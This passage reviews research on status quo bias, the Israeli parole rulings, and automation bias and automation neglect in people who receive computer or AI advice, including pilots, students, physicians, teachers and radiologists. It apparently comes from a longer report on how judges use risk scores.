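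The two accounts differ on plainly equivalent options. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being able to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85 percent kept their coin, although they would have lost nothing of value by swapping. This fits inertia, but anyone who saw no reason to swap would also have kept their coin. In an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman, most people traded an item for an identical one when they got a nickel for it.

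Gal also offered 133 students the same kind of risk in two ways. On a single bet, fewer than 2 percent would risk losing $100 for a chance to win $100, and the median student wanted a possible win of $500. But when they had $100 to divide between a safe 3 percent return and an even chance of doubling or losing the money, 78 percent put at least some of it on the gamble. Gal argues that refusing a bet keeps the status quo, while dividing the money has no status quo to keep. The tasks also differ in that students dividing the money could risk as little as $10, while the single bet put the full $100 at stake.

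*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* provides a better test, because its 143 participants chose between gambles for real money. They chose first from neutral pairs and then again after being given one of the gambles. Some gambles depended on a bag with 50 white and 50 black chips, and others on a bag with an unknown mix. Loss aversion predicts a bias toward the gamble people already own in every combination. The experimenters found that bias only when one gamble used the known bag and the other used the unknown bag. In those pairs, owning a gamble made people 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. Gal's account fits this result a little better, because people can compare two gambles of the same kind by their payoffs but may have no clear preference between a known risk and an unknown one.

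### How strong defaults are

A default often combines several of these causes. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons, with 73,675 participants, between choices where an option applies unless people decline it (opt-out) and choices where they have to ask for it (opt-in). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average.

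The effects varied widely. The default significantly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2 percent of the variation. The width of the confidence interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of almost 0.6. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of defaults would have an effect below 0.1 or above 1.3, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular default will do in a particular court.

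To explain the variation, two trained coders rated each study on three possible causes. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation from whoever set them, and when people were likely to see them as the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Chile, by contrast, once made opting out of organ donation much harder by requiring a notarized statement instead of a checked box. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the ratings are only rough approximations of what participants thought. Most of the variation remained unexplained even when the model included the ratings and the choice domain.

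Researchers have also argued about whether journals publish too few failures. For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated the average effect, and a correction for missing studies raised it to 0.80. The dispute is fiercer over nudges in general, which include defaults, plate sizes and reminders. A 2022 meta-analysis put their average effect at 0.43, and two reanalyses that corrected for publication bias cut it to about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both reanalyses assume a symmetric spread of true effects, which implies many unpublished negative results. Neither reanalysis shows that defaults don't work, and one names them as an exception, as the reviewer Laurens van Gestel notes in comments published with Chambers's *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (2023).

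Chambers accepted a plan by Yam and Feldman to repeat a well-known default experiment by Dinner and colleagues, in which people chose between two kinds of light bulb, one of which was already in the fixtures. Yam and Feldman argue that bulbs already in place are a status quo, not a default, and they planned to vary the two separately. They do not appear to have published results yet.

People who opt out of a default also differ from those who stay. In the *Choosing to search* experiment, people who rejected the default tended to find better options when they searched. The default still influenced choices after the researchers removed this self-selection.

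### The reversal test

A court debating a real policy cannot test for status quo bias as experimenters do, by changing which option is the status quo. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to look for the bias by argument instead. Someone might think that raising some quantity would be bad. If they think that lowering it would also be bad, they must believe that the current level is close to the best possible, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias becomes a likely explanation for their view.

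Suppose a county's matrix recommends release for defendants with an estimated risk of up to 25 percent, and a judge opposes both raising the cutoff to 30 percent and lowering it to 20. She may have a good reason: the county may have chosen 25 after studying the harms on each side, or any change might mean retraining everyone. But if the county copied the figure from its neighbor, 25 is unlikely to be the best number.

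Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who appeal to the costs or risks of change. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless they prevent it. Anyone who would let this happen has trouble arguing that the original level was best. Because doing nothing leads to the change, the example separates inaction from the status quo, as Ritov and Baron's experiments do.

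Some philosophers reply that existing things deserve some preference. G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. Jacob Nebel builds on this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) and concludes that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. The argument is persuasive for things that people value for their own sake. A town could reasonably keep a handsome old courthouse even if it could have a slightly better one. The argument is much weaker for the 25 percent cutoff, which is worth having only for its results.

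### The Israeli parole rulings

The best-known claim that judges favor the status quo comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). They studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards, made on 50 days over ten months. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65 percent of requests. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 percent after the break.

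The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then take the easier course of leaving the prisoner in prison. Denials did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for grants, and the written decisions were about half as long. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* presents the study as support for legal realism, the view that rulings depend on more than statutes and precedents. But the judges did not decide alone, since an Israeli parole board also has two voting members with experience in fields such as criminology or social work, according to *Long Road to Freedom*.

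Denial was the status quo in these cases, though not strictly a default. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, also point out that the 2011 study conjectured the status quo explanation but did not test it. Tired judges might instead become harsher, or more afraid of releasing someone dangerous, which would produce the same rulings. Cases in which the state wants to send a parolee back to prison could help separate these explanations. A tired judge who favors the status quo would leave the parolee free, while one who had become harsher would not.

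A more basic objection is that the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for representation. The figures partly support them, because even if every early case had a lawyer and no late case did, the success rate would fall only from 35 to 15 percent, not from 65 to nearly zero. But lawyers who put their strongest cases first could widen the gap.

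Andreas Glöckner showed in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that part of the decline could be a statistical artifact. Grants take longer than denials, so a judge can get through eight grants or eleven denials in an hour. An hour-long session therefore reaches a ninth, tenth or eleventh case only when it includes many denials, even if the judge never tires. The artifact grows if judges can tell roughly how long a case will take and put off a long one until after the break. Glöckner's simulations suggested that the 2011 study had overestimated the effect of hunger or fatigue, but they did not rule out such an effect.

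The size of the drop is a reason to doubt that fatigue explains it. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is an effect of 1.4 on Cohen's *h*, about twice the average effect of defaults. Fatigue would have to influence experienced judges far more than a pre-ticked box influences most people.

Levav, who co-wrote the 2011 study, returned to the Israeli courts with Meier and Avnaim in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025). They again find that judges deny parole more often the longer it has been since their last break. They treat a prisoner's place in the order of hearings as a matter of luck, and conclude that early release makes prisoners less likely to return to prison. If so, some prisoners who were denied parole because their hearing came long after a break became more likely to return to prison, and by that measure those denials were mistakes.

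This conclusion depends on early and late cases being comparable, which the critics dispute. If prisoners with late hearings were already more likely to reoffend, early release would look more beneficial than it is. Levav and colleagues report that the cases are largely comparable and that selection is unlikely to explain their results. A parole board could provide firmer evidence by hearing its cases in random order.

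## Flight simulator experiments on following automated advice

Researchers who run flight simulations choose in advance when the computer will be wrong, so, unlike researchers who study real rulings, they know which decisions are mistakes. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known of these experiments, which compared students who had a computer's help with students who did the same task alone. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details and describes four follow-up studies.

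### One hundred events

Each of the 80 students flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main task was to keep the aircraft's symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button. If three gauges entered their red zones at once, the correct response was to press a reset button. Each time the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press one of two buttons, depending on the marker's color.

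Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events and a false instruction, such as the wrong button to press, for another six, so about 94 percent of the instructions it gave were correct. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. In a questionnaire afterward, every student in the aided group remembered that the gauges were accurate, so none of them had a good reason to believe the aid over a gauge.

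The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3 percent) of the same six. Since the events were identical, the aid must have caused most of the misses. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of the six false instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

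### Better overall, worse when the aid was wrong

The abstract of the 1999 article stresses that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68. The two results fit together once the events are separated:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
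|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent or wrong (12 events) | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

As in the invented example of the judge with 100 cases, the aid prevented more errors than it caused. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about one event in five, it would have caused as many errors as it prevented. That calculation counts every error equally, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fire matters more than many late radio calls.

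The second row probably exaggerates the harm somewhat. The students without the aid got almost all of those 12 events right but only 82 percent of the other 88, although they had no help with either. Much of this gap may come from the scoring. On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any response, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing the event. On the other six, the unaided students received no false instruction to mislead them. The comparison of 2.44 misses with 0.18 is sounder, because both groups faced the same events under the same rule.

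The aided students would have scored 88 if they had followed the aid every time without checking the gauges. Their average was barely higher, because they caught between five and six of the aid's failures but made about five errors where it was right. The gauges were always accurate, so a perfectly attentive student would have scored 100.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its false instructions. On average, they thought it had announced 81 percent of the events and that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when both figures were really about 94 percent. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. (The NASA report's text describes this relationship backwards, but the correlations it lists are clear.) This correlation does not show that distrust protected them, since a student who catches more of the aid's mistakes will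 naturally remember more of them.

Errors were more closely related to how much responsibility the students had given the aid. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map followed more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed that it made them more accurate (0.59). Judged by total scores, this belief was correct for the group as a whole.

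The aided group did not keep the aircraft on target significantly better than the unaided group, and they rated the task as equally difficult. There is therefore no sign that the aid freed up attention for the joystick.

### Crews, training and reminders

Skitka's group tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. They ran a shorter version of the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The aid again left six events unannounced and gave six false instructions. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and the buttons. The copilot was supposed to help watch for events while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

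Having a partner made no significant difference to how many events participants missed or how many false instructions they followed. Across the whole experiment, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions on average. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, so the partners did not act as independent checks. The multiplications may have kept the copilots busy, or each partner may have left the watching to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Students in the first experiment similarly handed responsibility to the aid. According to the NASA report, a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

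The same experiment tested two other remedies. The researchers told a third of the participants that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another third that they had to. The last third also had to check, but the researchers first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and described the two kinds of error that result. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

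| Training | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Participants may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Participants must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Participants must check, and learn about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference, and even participants who received it followed 43 percent of the false instructions. The word "Verify" had no detectable effect. Participants may soon have stopped noticing it, since it appeared beside every instruction and nearly all the instructions were correct.

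None of the training reduced the number of missed events, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in the published version of the study. One likely reason is that a false instruction gives people an occasion to check, but when the aid gives no alert, they can catch the event only if they are already watching the gauges. Similarly, training judges to question a high risk score will not help them much with a threat that the score leaves out unless they also read the file.

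### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A student who follows a false instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked, seen the conflict and believed the computer anyway. Showing people the contrary evidence would help in the first case, but would do little for someone who has already seen and dismissed it.

Skitka's group tried to separate the two with written scenarios, in which nobody could overlook the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane and hearing a loud bang. The computer reports a fire in the first engine and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that the first engine is normal and the second is failing. The students chose which engine to turn off under different conditions. For example, the computer might be right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent, with the nearest airport far away.

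The researchers scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the conditions were balanced, a group with no preference for either source should average zero, and the students averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The average was −0.01 in a scenario about a car with a possible engine problem and 0.04 in one about an overheating nuclear reactor.

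Skitka concludes that the simulator errors came from not checking the gauges, since people did not discount the gauges when they had both readings in front of them. This evidence is indirect, because students reading the scenarios knew exactly how reliable each source was, had time to think, and had no joystick to operate. People who weigh two percentages sensibly on paper might still trust a computer's flashing warning over the gauges. The averages also hide differences between students. In the airplane scenario, the choices clustered around two points, one on each side of zero, with about as many students leaning toward the computer as toward the gauges.

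The scenarios also tested whether people had followed false instructions in the simulator because they prefer acting to waiting, regardless of which source recommends it. In the simulator, the aid usually told people to do something, while the gauges often indicated that they should do nothing. In the airplane scenario, both sources called for action, but in the other two only one did, sometimes the computer and sometimes the gauges.

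In the reactor scenario, the students did prefer a shutdown, whether the computer or the gauges pointed to one. They followed the computer in about 68 percent of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69 percent when they did. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity that might harm people nearby. In the car scenario, students leaned toward stopping in a safe neighborhood, but not in a dangerous one.

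Much of what Skitka calls an action bias looks like ordinary caution. Suppose the computer, which is right 80 percent of the time, warns of overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90 percent of the time, show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and overheating was as likely as not to begin with, there is still a 31 percent chance that the reactor is overheating. A sensible supervisor would probably accept a few hours without electricity to avoid a 31 percent risk of releasing radioactivity.

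The result also seems to conflict with the experiments by Ritov and Baron, whose participants favored doing nothing, but those participants were choosing between things like insurance policies, with no alarm sounding. After a warning, acting is often the safer choice, and people may be drawn to safety more than to action itself. For a judge, a high score is a kind of warning, and detention prevents the most visible kind of mistake. A preference for action cannot explain all the errors in the simulator, though. Students also followed the aid's instruction to press one button when the gauges called for another, so they would have been acting either way.

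### Professional pilots

Students with a few minutes' practice may rely on a computer because they have little skill of their own. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test of professional pilots, who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. The computer then displayed a false fire warning.

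Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire after the flight, they said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the correct rule but didn't follow it. Nobody flew the same scenario without the warning, but probably few pilots would have shut down a healthy engine for no reason.

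Some of them may not have realized that they had broken the rule. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots accustomed to computerized cockpits and found that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who recalls other signs of fire will sincerely report having checked. People's own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether they relied on the computer, and the same could apply to a judge who explains a detention order by listing reasons that match the risk score.

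Two other tests had a comparison group. In one that Aviation Today mentions, 75 percent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, against 25 percent of those with a paper one. The other, by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, dealt with ice on the aircraft and is summarized in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Some pilots had an aid that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and others had one that also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently from what the aid implied.

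Wrong advice did more harm with the aid that recommended an action. Many courts face a similar choice between showing judges only a score and adding a release recommendation. But the pilots had seconds to respond, and judges usually have longer.

### Which kind of accountability helped

People often take more care over a judgment when they know they will have to justify it. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues therefore made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on their errors. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that some pilots felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them. These pilots checked the computer against other cues significantly more often and made fewer errors.

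*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same relationship in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aid were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. In both cases the researchers measured how accountable people felt instead of assigning accountability, so they cannot show that it caused the checking. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots who had just flown well may also have been more willing to say they felt responsible for the result.

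Some evidence suggests that accountability can improve performance when researchers impose it. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that there is little research on the subject but cites two experiments that found this effect, one of them by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. In that experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, both of which careful checking improves.

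Judges already answer to appeal courts and, in many American states, to voters, but often for how a case turns out. As in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, a judge who expects blame for releasing someone against the algorithm's advice has a reason to follow that advice even when it is wrong. The experiments with pilots and students offer more support for holding people accountable for whether they checked the advice.

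### The attention model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute most of these errors to how people direct their attention. In their model, a person's initial readiness to rely on an aid depends on temperament, earlier experience and how reliable the aid seems. When the person has several things to do at once, they shift attention away from the information that could confirm or contradict the aid. As long as the aid is right, this does no harm, so the person has a reason to check even less next time. When the aid fails, the person either makes an error or notices the failure, and noticing it should lead to more checking.

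The model fits much of what Skitka's group found. The students had to watch three things and control a joystick, and the bias disappeared in the scenarios, where nothing competed for their attention. The model can also explain why students who thought poorly of the aid still followed it, because their attention could drift even if they didn't believe the aid was always right. It fits less well with the aided students' joystick scores, which should have improved if the students had shifted their attention to the joystick.

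A proper test has to record where people look. Manzey and colleagues did this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, engineering students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones each person had opened. In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and 14 worked without one. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

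Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Contrary to Skitka's explanation, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but they did not seem to have weighed the evidence and rejected it. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't match the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

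In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they showed.
- One had opened them all, recalled them correctly and followed the aid anyway.

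Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. Manzey and colleagues describe the middle group as looking without seeing, as when a driver looks straight at a cyclist and still pulls out. They attribute ten of the eleven errors to inattention and only one to a student knowingly preferring the aid to the evidence.

Three of the four people in the middle group recalled a normal flow of nitrogen, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when the reading was much lower. They may have barely looked at the number, as the researchers think. But they may also have read it correctly and then misremembered it to fit the decision they had just made, like the pilots who recalled cues that never appeared. We can't tell which happened from answers given after the decision, and four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

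The second experiment also tested the model's prediction about experience. Half the students had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the early error. The early error also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly after it did.

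The experiments gave less support to the prediction that people grow careless as an aid keeps being right. Five of the 44 students who had just seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, as did six of the 44 who had seen only five correct diagnoses. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings as time went on, but they mostly skipped those that were useful but not essential. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than like carelessness. But both experiments lasted only a few hours, and a habit of not checking might take months to form.

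A single failure can make people much more careful, yet Skitka's students went on following false instructions after several, possibly because they often didn't find out that the automation had failed. In the life-support task, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, but in the flight task, a gauge that a student had missed went back to normal by itself after ten seconds. Judges who detain people because of a mistaken score seldom find out either, since a defendant in jail has no chance to prove the score wrong.

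### Recent criticism

Nobody seems to have published an exact replication of the 1999 experiment, but later studies with other tasks have also found that correct advice improves performance and wrong advice harms it. Recent criticism concerns how to interpret the errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article from 2026, argues that the term covers two different faults. In weak automation bias, people follow the computer without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. The article compares the weak form to complacency and suggests that it may amount to negligence. It argues that the strong form involves transferring too much trust to the computer.

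Six of Manzey's eleven students showed the weak form, and one showed the strong form. The other four opened the readings but apparently did not take them in, so they fit neither definition well. They are also the hardest to detect. A court could easily record whether a judge opened the defendant's file before signing an order, but these four students would have passed that check.

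## Physicians and examiners given wrong AI advice

Most participants in the flight and life-support experiments were students who had just learned the task. Doctors and teachers have years of practice, which might help them notice when a computer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals advice with deliberate errors. The results are mixed, partly because professionals who follow wrong advice also disregard a lot of right advice.

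### Flawed diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 percent of each group chose to consult the chatbot.

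Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for those with unaltered ones.

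These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group working without the chatbot, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. Some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because the second group lacked correct advice on those three cases, not because the errors misled them. The trial also does not show whether the course made physicians more careful, since they had all taken it.

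### Teachers and a wrong grade

People can also defer too much to advice from another person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether an AI label makes this worse. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so it should have been 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so it should have been 2). The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

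This is how far the teachers' marks were from the correct ones, in points:

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have been off by three points. With harsh marks, the remaining error was 22 percent larger under the AI label after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differed by about 14 percent. With lenient marks, the label made no reliable difference, although the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analyzed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

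The teachers needed no special skill to see that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8. The experiment therefore tested whether they would overrule a mark, more than whether they could spot a subtle mistake. Most of the remaining error occurred even when the mark came from a colleague. Some of it may have been honest disagreement, for instance if a teacher thought one answer mattered more than the others. A group that graded without a suggested mark would have shown how much of the error was disagreement.

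Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little or no detectable effect among other teachers. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the contrasts are tentative, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise it better.

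Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent. That explanation is doubtful because the teachers in their study rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, and gave these ratings only after they had chosen a mark.

### How much experience helps

An older experiment with radiologists gives a clearer comparison by experience. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, the suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

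| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best, but even they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. All three groups must also have departed from good advice, because they gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right (left column). Someone who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70 percent of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 62 percent of the time and the very experienced ones 71 percent, only about one percentage point better than copying.

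These figures, like those from the trial in Pakistan, compare right advice with wrong advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, added a comparison with no advice. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the program marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

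Without the program, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that these harmless spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings. With the program, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The moderately experienced radiologists were certain in 18 readings without the program and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without it. Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence that great experience gives full protection.

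The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the program. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. More experienced radiologists found nearly all of them without it. A court might see the same trade-off if it gave a risk score to newly appointed judges, who would have more to learn from the score than experienced judges but less experience to check it against.

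Other research suggests that experts remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The problem is older than modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

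### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

When researchers show doctors an AI program's real predictions rather than planted errors, the more obvious problem is often that doctors under-use them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgment of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

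By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it by 4 percent, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's estimates did move their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's, and in a survey afterward only 16 percent of participants called the AI inaccurate.

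To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who weighed both sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, but the researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six. The correct odds are 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at only 32 percent.

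Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They use "automation bias" for the reverse, when *b* is larger than *d*. Their definition depends only on the relative weight given to the two sources, whether or not errors follow.

In some cases the AI's estimates made radiologists less accurate. Giving the AI too little weight should not do this by itself, because the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The researchers trace the loss of accuracy to a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a clear shadow and put the probability of disease at 70 percent. If the AI usually gives high estimates for such shadows but gives this one only 40 percent, the radiologist should become less confident. But 40 percent is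 well above the rate among patients in general, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident.

The data fit this account. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, though correct reasoning would have lowered them. The AI's estimates helped when they put the probability of a disease very low and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

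About 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Later research that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy when working alone reliably predicted who would benefit. People who judged their own ability more accurately tended to gain more. The researchers calculate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly.

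### An unfamiliar test and an underused chatbot

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) measured under-use of AI by comparing it with a test that doctors already knew. They gave 372 primary care physicians in Denmark written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians judged each patient from the symptoms, received a test result, and then judged again. Some were told that the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely, and others that it came from an AI tool. The researchers told both groups how accurate the test was, and the accuracy was the same. But the physicians who saw the AI result changed their estimates 41 percent less, and about a third largely ignored it.

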